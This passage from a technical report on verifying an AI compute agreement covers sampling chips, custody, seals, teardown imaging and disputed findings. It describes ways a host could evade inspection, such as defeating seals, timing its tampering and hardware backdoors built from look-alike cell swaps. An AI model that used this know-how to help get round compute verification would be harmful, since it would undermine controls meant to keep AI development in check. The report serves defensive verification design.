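With U at 1.5 and X at 10%, which they consider reasonable values, the agreement holds as long as W is below 74%. With U at 2, the limit drops to 56%, so even a modest head start would make cheating worthwhile. These inputs are judgements, but the model shows why the speed of a teardown matters. If a teardown reveals a violation after a week, the other side has time to catch up. If it takes a year, the host may already have a trained model that nobody can take back, and the threat to resume racing is a much weaker deterrent.

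### Unequal sampling between sites

As with lots of unequal size, the host can put its tampered chips wherever the sampling is lightest. Suppose one site has 20,000 chips and another has 80,000, and the parties draw 300 in all. If they drew 150 from each site, they would inspect one chip in 133 at the smaller site but only one in 533 at the larger. A host that put 1,000 tampered chips at the larger site would then face a detection probability of 85%. If the parties instead drew 60 chips from the smaller site and 240 from the larger, in proportion to their size, the probability would be 95% whichever site held the 1,000 tampered chips.

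The parties might agree to sample a military site at a lower rate because the host considers it sensitive, or a remote site because it is hard to reach. Either would then become the best place to cheat, and a site exempt from sampling could hold any number of tampered chips. If the parties must make an exception, they could require the host to use the chips there only for work that would do little to help a violation.

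Some inequality in sampling rates is justified. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where violations would be more profitable, and that violations will also be concentrated there. Fast connections between chips are valuable for training, so a chip in a large, well-connected cluster may deserve a higher sampling rate than one in a small office server. The extra chips should be added to the proportional sample, because reducing the samples at other sites would create a new weak point.

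### Tampering between rounds

A host that knows the dates of the draws can start altering its chips the day after one draw and try to finish before the next. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods, and a host that can count the visits. If the inspector can commit to its random strategy, the host obeys the rules as long as visits remain. After the last visit, it can break them without risking inspection. If an agreement allowed exactly four draws a year and the fourth came in September, for example, the host could tamper with its chips for the rest of the year without risking another draw.

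It helps if the host can't tell when an inspection has taken place. Avenhaus compares the two situations over a year with one inspection at some point and a thorough one at the end. The host gains more the longer its violation goes unnoticed. If the first inspection makes no errors, the penalty must be worth at least half of what a full year of undetected cheating would bring when the host can see that inspection happen, but only about 37% when it can't.

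A host will almost certainly notice when inspectors take 300 of its chips, but the parties can still prevent it from learning anything about the next draw. For instance, they could use a joint random number each week to decide whether to hold a draw, with a 1 in 13 chance. This gives four draws a year on average, and a draw one week doesn't change the chance of a draw the next. A four-week violation would then face at least one draw about 27% of the time. If the host knew the dates, it could start just after a draw and face none. But with random draws, there would also be no draw in a given half-year about 12% of the time.

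Small, frequent draws avoid such gaps, as the earlier comparison of quarterly and monthly draws showed, but inspectors would have to visit the host's sites all year.

Timing protects the host less if its tampering is permanent. The host can restore a chip's software after a violation but can't repair a cut circuit, so any later draw could catch the altered chips until they leave the register. Good timing still lets the host delay discovery, which may be enough if it finishes the forbidden model first.

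### Several owners pooling their chips

Companies or agencies could each contribute a few tampered chips to a shared run. Shavit considers this especially relevant between states, because a government could force several firms to take part. Scher and Thiergart expect that attempts to evade an agreement banning large training runs would be covert and might spread the work widely.

Suppose that ten firms own 100,000 chips each and that each firm tampers with 100 of its chips, making 1,000 tampered chips in total. An inspector who drew 298 chips at random from one firm would have a 26% chance of drawing a tampered one. Drawing 298 from every firm would raise the chance to 95%, but 2,980 chips would be destroyed. If one firm had all 1,000 tampered chips among its own 100,000, drawing 298 from that firm would give the same 95% chance.

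Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling their combined stock. He accepts that this takes many more samples and is likely to be feasible only for the largest runs. In an agreement between two states, the host should therefore be the state, with a single register for all the firms and agencies under its control. Otherwise a government could split its chips among new companies until each had too few tampered chips to be worth looking for. If inspectors confirm that a chip from one firm was tampered with, they should also draw extra samples from the others, since the chip may have been part of a shared project.

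### Drawn chips that are lost or dead

A host whose tampered chip comes up in the draw may say it has lost the chip. If the parties accepted one such excuse per draw without consequences, the host would escape whenever they drew at most one tampered chip. With 100 tampered chips and a sample of 2,950, its chance of escape would rise from 5% to about 20%. The parties would have to draw about 4,650 chips to bring that chance back to 5%.

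Aarne and Petrie point out that an owner could also smuggle chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit. A missing chip may therefore be evidence of a violation even if nobody has altered it.

An agreement could deal with these excuses as follows:

1. The host must deliver a dead chip like any other, because a teardown doesn't require the chip to work.
2. If a fire or accident has destroyed the chip, the host must deliver the remains and let inspectors see the place where it happened.
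3. A chip that the host can't produce counts as a failed inspection, unless the host reported the loss before the register closed for that draw and inspectors accepted the explanation.
4. The parties never draw a replacement for a missing chip.

The third point takes the presumption that Baker and colleagues describe for refusals to cooperate and extends it to missing chips, which can be hard on an honest host. If the host had unknowingly mislaid one chip in 10,000, a draw of 300 would include a missing chip about 3% of the time. With four draws a year, that would happen in about one year in nine, so ending the agreement over one missing chip would be reckless.

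The response could instead grow with the number of missing chips. After one missing chip, the parties could draw extra chips from the same server, delivery and repair workshop, so that the host would lose more chips by making the excuse than it would save. Three missing chips in one draw of 300 would be much harder to excuse, since at a loss rate of one in 10,000 this would happen by accident only about once in 230,000 draws.

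A host could also report its tampered chips as lost before the register closes and the sample is drawn. An agreement therefore needs a limit on unexplained losses over the whole year, and that limit depends on the smallest number of chips that would be useful to the host. Fifty chips are only 0.05% of a stock of 100,000, but they could complete the run of 10^23 operations in about two months.

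## Keeping custody of a chip from rack to laboratory

Suppose the draw picks chip 40,217, one of eight in a server at site 12, and the laboratory that will take it apart is in another country. On the way there, the host could swap it for a clean chip, or the inspector could alter it so that the examiners find tampering the host didn't do.

The confidence a random draw produces depends on continuity of knowledge, according to MacArthur and colleagues. A gap weakens the evidence even if nobody meant to cheat. The IAEA said it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of declared nuclear material in Iran after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, according to the Associated Press's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025).

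The table gives one possible sequence of steps for keeping custody of a sampled chip. It builds on Shavit's outline of an inspection and on nuclear practice. No trial of it on AI chips is publicly known.

| Step | What the host could do | What the inspector could do | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Replace tampered chips with clean ones | Call needless inspections to disrupt work | Times of the freeze and the draw |
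| Freezing the rack | Open the server during the freeze | Photograph neighbouring machines | Camera footage, power logs, list of equipment brought in |
| Identity check | Have another device answer for the chip | Load hidden software through the test cable | Signed transcript, firmware hashes before and after |
| Shutdown | Erase malicious firmware along with its data | Copy the model from memory | Earlier firmware hashes, record of everything connected to the chip |
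| Removal of storage | Take out an added component with the drives | Steal or copy a drive | Parts list, photographs before and after |
| Extraction of the board | Swap or damage it out of view | Attach a component or cut a wire | Continuous film from both sides |
| Sealing | Fit a seal that it can reopen | Fit a seal that it can reopen | Photographs and secret codes for each side's seal |
| Transport | Swap the container | Plant an altered chip | Seals, escorts' log |
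| Storage | Replace the chip | Copy its design or alter it | Seals, both sides' locks and cameras |
| Opening | Claim that the wrong chip has arrived | Pocket a fragment or mislabel an image | Repeated identity check, film, retained fragments |

### The hours after the draw

When the parties reveal the seed, the host learns which chips it must hand over. If inspectors arrive two days later, technicians have had time to replace a tampered chip or unplug a component they had added to its board. Naming only the site in advance doesn't solve this, because the host knows which of its chips are altered and could remove them all from that site as soon as it heard that inspectors were coming.

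The parties should therefore freeze the hardware at every site before they reveal the seed. Until inspectors reach the selected chips, nobody may open a server or move hardware, but the machines can keep computing. The freeze delays repairs. At the failure rates given earlier, 100,000 chips would have roughly 9 to 25 GPU faults a day, so a two-day freeze would leave up to about 50 faults unrepaired.

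The New START nuclear treaty also restricted movements at a site before an inspection. Separately, it required Russia to notify the United States 48 hours before a missile left its production plant, which gave American satellites and other monitoring systems time to observe it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. An agreement on chips could similarly require a host to give notice before moving chips between sites.

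Cameras and power logs could show whether the host has kept to the freeze. Aarne and Petrie propose that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras over clusters, and that the video must not reveal what the machines are computing. The cameras might therefore cover only the aisles and rack doors. FlexHEG power logs would show whether a chip had been off during the freeze. A tampered chip's log might be false, so the inspector should compare it with the video and with a power meter that both sides have sealed.

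Cameras and power logs may not reveal a change of software. Shavit warns that a host might install the approved firmware only shortly before an inspection, and suggests that chips attest to their firmware at an earlier date. The inspector could then compare the firmware hash at the visit with one the chip signed before the draw.

### Checking identity while the chip still works

Inspectors should identify the chip before anyone switches it off, because the electronic checks need power. They can start with the serial number, as Shavit proposes. A match suggests that this is the chip drawn in the sample and that the host has not secretly resold it. But the smuggling case showed that labels are weak evidence, and altered firmware or a device wired between the chip and the reader could return any serial number the host wanted.

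A challenge that the chip must answer with its private key, as in attestation, is harder to fake, but it proves nothing if the host has extracted the key. Even if the key is still in the chip, the host could put a clean chip in the server and relay the challenge to the tampered one in another room. To prevent relaying, the parties could repeat the challenge at the laboratory on a jointly built test bench, in a room that blocks outside signals.

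A physically unclonable function is a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental manufacturing variations. For example, when one common type of memory starts up, its cells settle into a pattern of 0s and 1s that is nearly the same every time on one chip but differs between chips. Forden proposes using such circuits to identify nuclear warheads. The parties would record a circuit's responses to many inputs at the factory and compare them with its responses during inspections.

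The circuit has no stored key to extract, but someone with unlimited access could record enough responses to build an imitation. To prevent this, Forden's device would respond to only 10,000 challenges, about 5,000 of them at the factory, before tiny gears broke its connections. Both sides would have to be present to open the container holding the recorded responses. AI chips already in use were not built with such a limit, and their owners may have had years to record responses from any such circuit in them.

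Inspectors could also compare photographs of the package, the casing around the silicon. Under magnification, scratches, the grain of the material and the edges of printed characters may differ from chip to chip. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) describes a similar check for some fibre-optic seals. Inspectors photograph the end of a fibre bundle, and a later photograph looks different if someone has cut or replaced the bundle.

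Identifying a chip by its surface requires a reference photograph from before installation, and heat or repairs might later alter the surface. A matching package also doesn't prove that the silicon inside is original, since a skilled workshop might be able to replace it. The parties would have to test the method on AI chips before relying on it.

### Clearing the host's models without clearing the evidence

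A chip in a training cluster holds part of a model in its working memory, which the host will want to clear before the chip leaves. This memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Other memory on the chip or its board keeps its contents, including firmware and logs. In one version of Shavit's design, the chip also stores hashes of its training records there. These don't reveal the model, so they can safely leave with the chip. The inspector needs this permanent memory intact, and a host allowed to clear it could replace malicious firmware with the approved version.

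The parties could clear the chip as follows:

1. The host moves its work to other machines.
2. The chip signs hashes of its firmware and logs, and both sides keep copies.
3. A program that both sides have reviewed overwrites the working memory.
4. The host's technician cuts the power, and everyone waits for an agreed time before touching the board.
5. The host removes the storage drives while inspectors check each part against a list, so that nothing else leaves with them.

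Cutting the power also erases any malicious program that exists only in working memory. A teardown would not have found it anyway, because such a program leaves no mark on the silicon.

If the chip was imported, the host may also worry that a backdoor has copied parts of a model into permanent memory, which the overwriting program doesn't reach. The host could insist that examiners read this memory only while the host is present, and that the parties destroy the memory afterwards.

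### Removing the chip and choosing where to examine it

A bare chip is small enough to swap in a moment of distraction. MacArthur and colleagues describe a similar problem with radiation detectors, where small modules are easier to transport but inspectors may lose track of them if they are too small. A sensible choice is to remove the AI chip still mounted on its own board, with its heat sink attached. The whole assembly is harder to hide than a bare chip, and it preserves any component that the host has added to the board. The host's technician should do the work while the inspector watches and films, so that the inspector cannot plant anything.

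Shavit suggests that inspecting chips in the data centre may be cheaper when several of the sampled chips are in the same facility. Moving them to a neutral site keeps foreign inspectors out of the data centre, and is practical because the chips generally sit in servers that are easy to remove.

A teardown requires electron microscopes and delayering equipment, which a host with 20 sites is unlikely to have at every site. Most drawn chips would therefore have to travel, and the parties must decide where inspectors first see them. If the host alone brings the server to a neutral site, joint custody begins only there, and only the identity checks protect against a swap on the way. This is risky if the host may have extracted keys. As a compromise, the host's staff could carry the server to a room at the edge of the building, along a route that both sides' cameras cover.

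In the Los Alamos method, the inspector examines its copy in its own laboratory. A host is unlikely to accept this for AI chips, because the inspector could study the design at leisure, or cut a circuit and blame the host. A laboratory that neither side can enter alone would prevent both, but the inspector would have less time and privacy for its work.

### How well seals protect the container

A seal is supposed to leave evidence that someone has opened a container, but it doesn't keep anyone out. An attacker defeats it by opening the container and then restoring the seal, or fitting a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing.

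Johnston reports that the seal-testing team he led at Los Alamos defeated all 244 designs it studied closely, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards. The fastest attack on each seal took 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5. Half of the successful attacks took no more than 12 minutes to devise, although becoming proficient often took much longer. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it.

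These results come from attacks by one well-practised person working alone with low-tech tools, according to *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006). An attack counted as successful if it reliably went undetected under the inspection procedure that the seal's users followed. If there were no known users, Johnston's team used the manufacturer's recommended procedure or one that it considered typical.

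The team developed 393 attacks but tried only 14% of them on the people who used or inspected the seals, half in rigorous blind tests and half informally. For another 52%, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own judgement. The tests are therefore better evidence of how quickly a practised attacker can work than of how often a well-trained inspector would be fooled. But a state could bring far more resources to an attack than one person with cheap tools. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, a paper about computer equipment, Johnston and Garcia also report that they learned to defeat all 94 seals they studied.

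A tamper-indicating enclosure is a container designed to show damage if anyone opens it. Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, treat such enclosures as another form of seal. In their experience, an adhesive label or a mechanical switch is about as good as no tamper detection. Seventy-two tamper-detection experts did no better than guessing when Johnston's team asked them to identify food and drug packages that a student had tampered with. Aarne and Petrie call for "highly secure tamper-evident packaging" for shipments between factories, but the parties should have skilled attackers test any packaging before trusting it.

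Johnston says about 60% of the attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, mostly changes in how people install and check seals. For example, inspectors can compare each seal with a genuine sample, and keep used seals away from anyone who might use their parts to make counterfeits.

Johnston's team also built prototypes of what he calls anti-evidence seals, which hold a secret from the start and erase it when someone opens the container. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until the inspection, and an attacker can hide or erase that sign. One of the prototypes, the Time Trap, sits inside the container and cost less than $8 in parts. When the container opens, it displays the time and a code calculated from the time and a secret key, then erases the key. An intruder can't work out which code the seal should display at the official opening. Because the seal is inside, damage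 to it is also harder to pass off as an accident in transit.

Anyone who knows the secret could open the container and reset the seal, so each side should fit its own seal and keep the secret from the other. Either side might fear that the other's seal contains a microphone. The sides could use the Los Alamos selection here too, with each bringing several seals and letting the other pick some at random to examine.

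### Guarding the chip in transport and storage

During transport, one person from each side can stay with the container. Nuclear facilities have a similar two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present near sensitive material. Johnston and Warner compared security measures against 25 warning signs of ineffective security. In their opinion, six are typical of the two-person rule and 16 are typical of seals, though they note that the rule has received little study. Two people from rival states have less reason to cover for each other than two colleagues do.

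Storage is harder because 300 chips may arrive together and wait months for examination. A seal that a practised attacker can defeat in 43 seconds offers little protection over that time unless something else keeps people away from it. Each side therefore needs its own lock and cameras on the storeroom.

The parties could also watch what enters and leaves the laboratory. Forden recalls that American and Soviet inspectors monitored everything that left the missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna under the INF Treaty, which banned a class of nuclear missiles. Checking everything that goes in or out through a single laboratory gate would make it harder to bring in a replacement chip or carry out a sampled one.

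### Opening the chip in front of witnesses

On the day of the teardown, witnesses from both sides compare the seals with the earlier photographs, open the container and repeat the electronic identity checks. They must finish these checks before cutting into the protective enclosure of a flexHEG device. Aarne and Petrie intend such a device to disable itself when it detects tampering, and it can't distinguish an authorised examiner from an attacker.

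The examiners can then link the chip's key to its physical appearance. They remove the heat sink, photograph the package and fit a temporary cooler. They hash the photographs together with a fresh random number and have the chip sign the hash.

The chip can sign only while it has power and its signing circuits work. Once the examiners remove the upper wiring, they can no longer use its key or a physically unclonable function to identify it. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* leaves this problem unsolved but suggests using the chip's remaining parts as evidence or putting a watermark in the hardware. A watermark in the circuit pattern would be identical on every chip printed from that pattern, so it could link a fragment to a design but not to a particular chip.

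The examiners could carry the chip's identity forward in other ways:

- After the last signature, they engrave a jointly chosen random number on a part of the silicon that will survive.
- They film without a break and include the edges of the silicon in every image, so that small irregularities link each layer to the one before.
- They cut off a strip before delayering and give each side a piece. The cut edges should fit the rest of the chip, and the pieces will still exist if the parties later disagree about the finding.
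- They read the serial number from the silicon. In some chips it is stored in tiny fuses, and a microscope may show which ones the factory has blown.

The microscope might also reveal the private key, so the inspector should stop accepting the chip's signatures once the teardown begins.

### A rule for broken seals

Some seals will look suspicious even though nobody has touched the chip. *Towards Better Tamper & Intrusion Detection* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2003) estimates that inspectors typically can't tell whether about 2% of seals have been tampered with. The causes include manufacturing defects, installation errors, flat batteries, wear and actual tampering. The paper advises users to decide in advance how to handle such cases. The IAEA reports that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, of which 2% would be about 560. In a draw of 300 chips, each in its own container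 with two seals, about 12 containers would have at least one doubtful seal.

If a broken seal cancelled the result, the host could break the seals on chips it knew had been tampered with, but if it counted as a violation, the inspector could break one and accuse the host. Knowing whose seal is broken doesn't help much. When only the host's seal is damaged, the inspector may have opened the container and then restored its own seal, or the host may have damaged its own seal to make the inspector look guilty.

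The parties could instead treat every broken or doubtful seal in the same way, without deciding who was to blame:

1. The examiners tear down the chip anyway and record the result.
2. A clean result doesn't count towards the sample, because the host may have swapped the chip.
3. A finding of tampering counts as a violation only if nobody could have made the alteration since the last sound check. Rearranging thousands of transistors would require a chip factory, for example, but a workshop might cut a single wire in a short time.
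4. The parties randomly draw four more chips, three with the same handling history and one from the same production batch. They count these results separately and share the cost of the chips.

A seal that records when it was opened would narrow the period in which someone could have altered the chip.

In the earlier example, the 200 chips altered at site 12 belong to a group of 250 that technicians had switched off. If the host broke the seal on one of the altered chips, the three extra chips from that group would include at least one altered chip about 99% of the time. If a saboteur had altered a whole production batch, the one extra chip from that batch would always be altered.

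The inspector would also gain little from breaking seals. It couldn't choose the extra chips or take them home, and it would have to pay half their cost. Twelve doubtful containers would add 48 teardowns to a draw of 300. If 2% of seals are normally doubtful, a draw would have more than 20 doubtful containers by chance only about 1% of the time. If that happened, a neutral body could take over the storeroom, but the extra draws should continue, because stopping them would reward a host that broke many seals.

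The rule works less well if the host has altered only a few unrelated chips by hand. The four extra chips would then almost certainly be clean, so by breaking one seal the host could leave inspectors with grounds for suspicion instead of proof of a violation.

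## Examining the chips together and settling disputed findings

Once the examiners know they have the right chip, they must decide whether its circuits match the agreed design. Both sides need to accept the design file before anyone sees the images, because otherwise whichever side disliked the result could blame the file.

### What the examiners compare the chip with

Engineers describe a chip in code, then convert the code into a netlist and the netlist into a layout file, which gives the shape and position of every feature on every layer. The foundry prints the chip from this file. Flashbots argues that examiners need a layout file that they can trace back to the original code.

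Chip companies guard these layout files closely. Foundries also make customers sign confidentiality agreements covering them, because a layout reveals details of the manufacturing process. According to Flashbots, the most advanced process for which a foundry has published details is 130 nanometres, many generations behind those used to make current AI chips.

The parties would therefore have to work with a secret reference. The vendor could publish a hash of the layout file before the first draw, then load the file onto a computer that stays in the joint laboratory. Each chip revision would need its own file. The parties would also need a list of permitted differences, because vendors blow tiny fuses to record serial numbers and switch off faulty parts. If the list were too loose, a host could pass off tampering as a factory repair.

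A chip that matches the layout file may still contain a backdoor. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) distinguishes a designer who builds in a secret function from a manufacturer who changes the design during production. Suppose a chip's signature-checking circuit secretly accepts a second key. A teardown may reveal this function if the manufacturer added it, because the chip will differ from the layout file. If the designer added it, every chip will match the file, and only a review of the design could reveal it.

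### The order of the tests

Each stage of a teardown destroys evidence, so the agreement should fix the order in advance. One possible sequence is:

1. Examiners run the tests that leave the chip intact and read its permanent memory.
2. They remove the package and photograph both faces of the silicon, looking for holes and repairs.
3. They expose one layer and scan it. Both sides receive the images as the microscope produces them, and hash them immediately.
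4. A program compares the images with the layout file and flags every difference.
5. People from both sides look at the flagged places, and clean and rescan them if necessary.
6. Both sides sign off the layer, and only then do the technicians remove it.
7. After the last layer, the examiners record a match, an unexplained difference or an incomplete result.

A result is incomplete if dirt or damage hides part of a layer that the parties agreed to check. It shouldn't count as a clean sample, because a host's technician could ruin the one spot that mattered.

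The rules should also specify what each side may ask of the other. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain ran an exercise in which one team played a host dismantling nuclear warheads and another played a party monitoring it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes a Los Alamos review of the friction between them. The monitoring team didn't expect to justify its tests or its decisions about equipment. The host team expected an equal say, partly because a badly run test could wrongly suggest that it had broken the treaty. The monitors found the host's questions intrusive, and their refusals made the host doubt their sincerity. Rivals in a real inspection would probably fare worse than these allies did in an exercise. An agreement could list the tests the inspector may demand without giving reasons, and guarantee the host a copy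 of every result.

### How often imaging finds an altered circuit

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, measured how well examiners can find small changes in real chips. The team used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate, made with processes from 90 to 28 nanometres. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so one group secretly altered the layout files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). The chips then differed from the files as if a factory had tampered with them.

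The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip. The first team made ten changes to each file at random positions. Four made the chip appear to have an extra logic cell where the file showed only filler, and six made it appear to have the wrong cell. The other team did not know what the changes were or where they were. It ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, scanned the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used a program to compare each cell with the file.

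In 2026, other researchers tried a new method on the same images (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*). The table gives both sets of results. Its false-alarm figures cover replaced cells only.

| Process size | Cells on the chip | Extra cells found (2023) | Replaced cells found (2023) | False alarms (2023) | Replaced cells found (2026) | False alarms (2026) |
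|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells, all on the 28-nanometre chip. With so few trials, finding three out of six fits a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The search for extra cells also produced 21 false alarms, 17 of them on the smallest chip. Dust caused some of these, and on that chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells. The team expected a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the results.

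### Different cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells by concentrating on vias, the vertical connections that appear in the images as bright dots. They averaged 50 examples of each cell type to get a clean pattern of dots, then checked whether each cell matched the pattern for its labelled type better than the pattern for any other type. The thousands of false alarms in the 65-nanometre images occurred because bright specks looked like vias.

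But the replacements in the 2023 test were random, and a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all cells that have the same width but different functions. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs had identical patterns of vias. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips each had one such pair, and the closest pair on the 65-nanometre chip was nearly identical. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other, as with an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the 1 on unchanged.

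They then used such pairs to design a backdoor for a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. The team tested the designs only in simulation. An examiner with images like those from 2023 would have almost no chance of seeing the 28-nanometre swap, so the teardown sensitivity, q, would be close to zero.

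A sharper microscope would reduce noise, but it can't distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. Some microscope techniques also show dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, and might distinguish some of these cells. Dorschel and colleagues expect these techniques to be expensive and difficult to apply to a whole chip.

Designers of new chips can avoid the problem by excluding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. Doing so made the 28-nanometre design only 0.013% larger and less than 0.05% slower. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. For chips already in use, the parties could at least list every place where the design contains a confusable cell, and not claim to have checked those places from such images.

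### How far the results carry over to AI chips

Puschner and colleagues scanned just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip in about 36 hours. The main die of an Nvidia H100 covers about 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same speed would need about three and a half years to scan a single layer. More or faster microscopes would shorten this, but the H100's features are much smaller and would need finer images.

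Larger chips also produce more false alarms. Counting both kinds of change, the 2023 method raised 360 false alarms on the 28-nanometre chip. At the same rate per square millimetre, a chip the size of an H100 would produce about 305,000. People would have to check them all. To limit wrongful findings to one clean chip in 1,000, they could wrongly confirm only about one false alarm in 300 million. No reviewer could be that accurate with one look at each image, so a finding would need fresh images and independent confirmation.

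Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as features shrink further. They base this on a single 28-nanometre library (a foundry's set of standard cells), and they mention another study that found no identical via patterns in a 55-nanometre library. The choice of library may therefore matter as well as feature size.

Both studies also concern changes made before or during manufacture. A host that tampers with a finished chip can't swap one printed cell for another. It would more likely cut or connect wires, which are mostly in layers that Puschner and colleagues didn't scan. Shavit's argument that physical attacks leave lasting damage suggests that this tampering may be easier to find, but neither study tested that. An inspector should therefore use separate sensitivities for factory and workshop tampering, and shouldn't assume that q is 37/40 when planning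 a draw of AI chips.

Other factory attacks may leave the layout unchanged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) considers attacks that include malicious circuit blocks bought from other companies, altered dopants and the substitution of one die for another inside the package. Comparing the silicon with its layout misses a malicious block that is already in the design, and may miss altered dopants. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews the available defences and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and suggests that neutral bodies carry out verification.

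### Faster teardowns and what counts as one sample

Examiners could save time by scanning only part of the chip, such as a security module that checks firmware signatures. A module of one square millimetre would be about as large as the area scanned on the 28-nanometre chip. But a chip examined this way counts as a sample only for tampering inside the module, because q is zero for a change anywhere else.

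A laboratory could also process several chips at once. Each would still get a full examination and count as one sample, but bad etching fluid could ruin the whole batch. It would be sensible to put chips from the same lot in different batches.

Technicians could also examine different layers on different copies of a chip. With ten copies, they could go straight to a different set of layers on each, rather than work through all ten sets on one chip. The work would finish sooner, but ten destroyed chips would give only one complete set of images.

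How many samples the ten chips count as depends on the tampering. If a foundry altered every chip in a lot and all ten came from that lot, the combined images would show the alteration just as one complete teardown would, so the ten chips would count as one sample of the lot. Mixing chips from different lots would weaken the test, because the layer that was altered in one lot might be imaged on a clean chip from another.

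If a host altered chips individually, a tampered chip might be among the ten but supply the wrong layers. If the alteration is visible in only one of the ten sets of layers, the chance of scanning that set on the tampered chip is 10%. If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips were tampered with, the parties would have to destroy nearly 3,000 chips instead of 298 to have a 95% chance of finding one. This shortcut is therefore much better for detecting factory tampering than tampering in the rack.

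### Testing the examiners with planted changes

The parties can measure q by giving the examiners chips that someone has deliberately altered. In the Flashbots workshop's sketch, the manufacturer commits to a list of such chips and reveals it after the examiners have reported. This exposes careless examiners. But *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* also warns that the manufacturer would have to cooperate, which might create new opportunities for attack.

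If the examiners recognise all of 14 planted chips, the parties can be 95% confident that q is at least 80% for that kind of alteration. A claim of 90% would require 29 out of 29, and 95% would require 59 out of 59. Each kind of tampering needs its own test, because examiners who are good at finding cut wires may still miss swapped cells.

Manufacturing a batch of altered AI chips would be very expensive. The parties could instead alter the reference file, as the 2023 study did. For each chip, a neutral body could make ten secret changes to the analysts' copy of the file, and commit to them beforehand. A draw of 300 chips would then include 3,000 tests of the imaging and analysis at little extra cost. If each side's analysts got a different set of changes, a difference that both reported would probably be real. To test for workshop tampering, someone would still have to cut wires in actual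 chips.

Without the commitment, a host might dismiss a real finding as one of the planted tests. The commitment should state the exact location and nature of each change, not just the chip's number.

The Flashbots group couldn't decide what to do when an examiner failed to flag a chip on the planted list. The examiner might have been careless, or the manufacturer might have lied about altering the chip. Two states could resolve much of this by having both sides watch the alteration and keep the images. After the list is opened, they can look at the exact place where the chip was altered. If the change is visible, the examiner missed it, and if it isn't, the imaging method can't detect it.

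The group also didn't know how to handle a case where an examiner flags a chip that isn't on the list. The examiner might have found real tampering, made an honest mistake or invented the finding. Planted chips can show how often an examiner misses known changes, but not whether an unexpected finding is genuine.

### Working through a disputed finding

Suppose examiners are taking apart chip 40,217 from site 12. After they have removed the top layers, an image shows a gap in a wire of the circuit that checks firmware signatures. The inspector reports tampering. The host says the gap is a manufacturing flaw or, if not, that the inspector's technicians caused it.

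A gap in the signature-checking circuit is suspicious, but its location alone is weak evidence that it is deliberate. If each chip has 20 harmless flaws at random places and the circuit takes up a thousandth of the chip's area, 300 chips would have 6,000 flaws, about six of them in that circuit. The gap's effect is stronger evidence. A random break in a working circuit would often make a chip fail the vendor's tests, so a gap that disables only the signature check is harder to explain by chance.

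The layers around the gap can show when it appeared. If the earlier images show undamaged material above the gap and the silicon behind it is intact, nobody could have reached the wire after manufacture. If a hole leads to the gap, someone cut the wire after manufacture. Circuit-editing tools can work through the back of a chip, so examiners need photographs of both faces taken before the teardown. If the hole appears in those photographs, the custody records may show when someone could have made it. If it doesn't, someone made it in the laboratory.

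Witnesses can confirm that nobody swapped the chip, but they can't see a wire a few dozen nanometres wide. Giving both sides the images at the same moment stops either from editing them later. Both copies still come from one microscope, which someone might have rigged, so each side could bring its own and scan the disputed spot before the technicians remove the layer.

The parties can re-examine a disputed spot with a second microscope or at a second laboratory only if the technicians stop when the program flags a difference. Once the technicians grind the spot away, the parties have only the images. In the 2023 study, scanning the four chips took about 146 hours and the automatic comparison about 14, so waiting for the comparison would have added roughly a tenth to the scanning time. Reviewing the flagged places takes longer.

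Sister chips, which share the sampled chip's production or handling history, can help in that case. The parties could draw one or two with each sampled chip and keep them sealed until the result is final. If a sister has the same gap, a random flaw is very unlikely to be the cause. At site 12, technicians had altered 200 of the group of 250 switched-off chips, so a single sister from that group would be altered about 80% of the time. But a clean sister doesn't clear the host, which may have altered only one chip.

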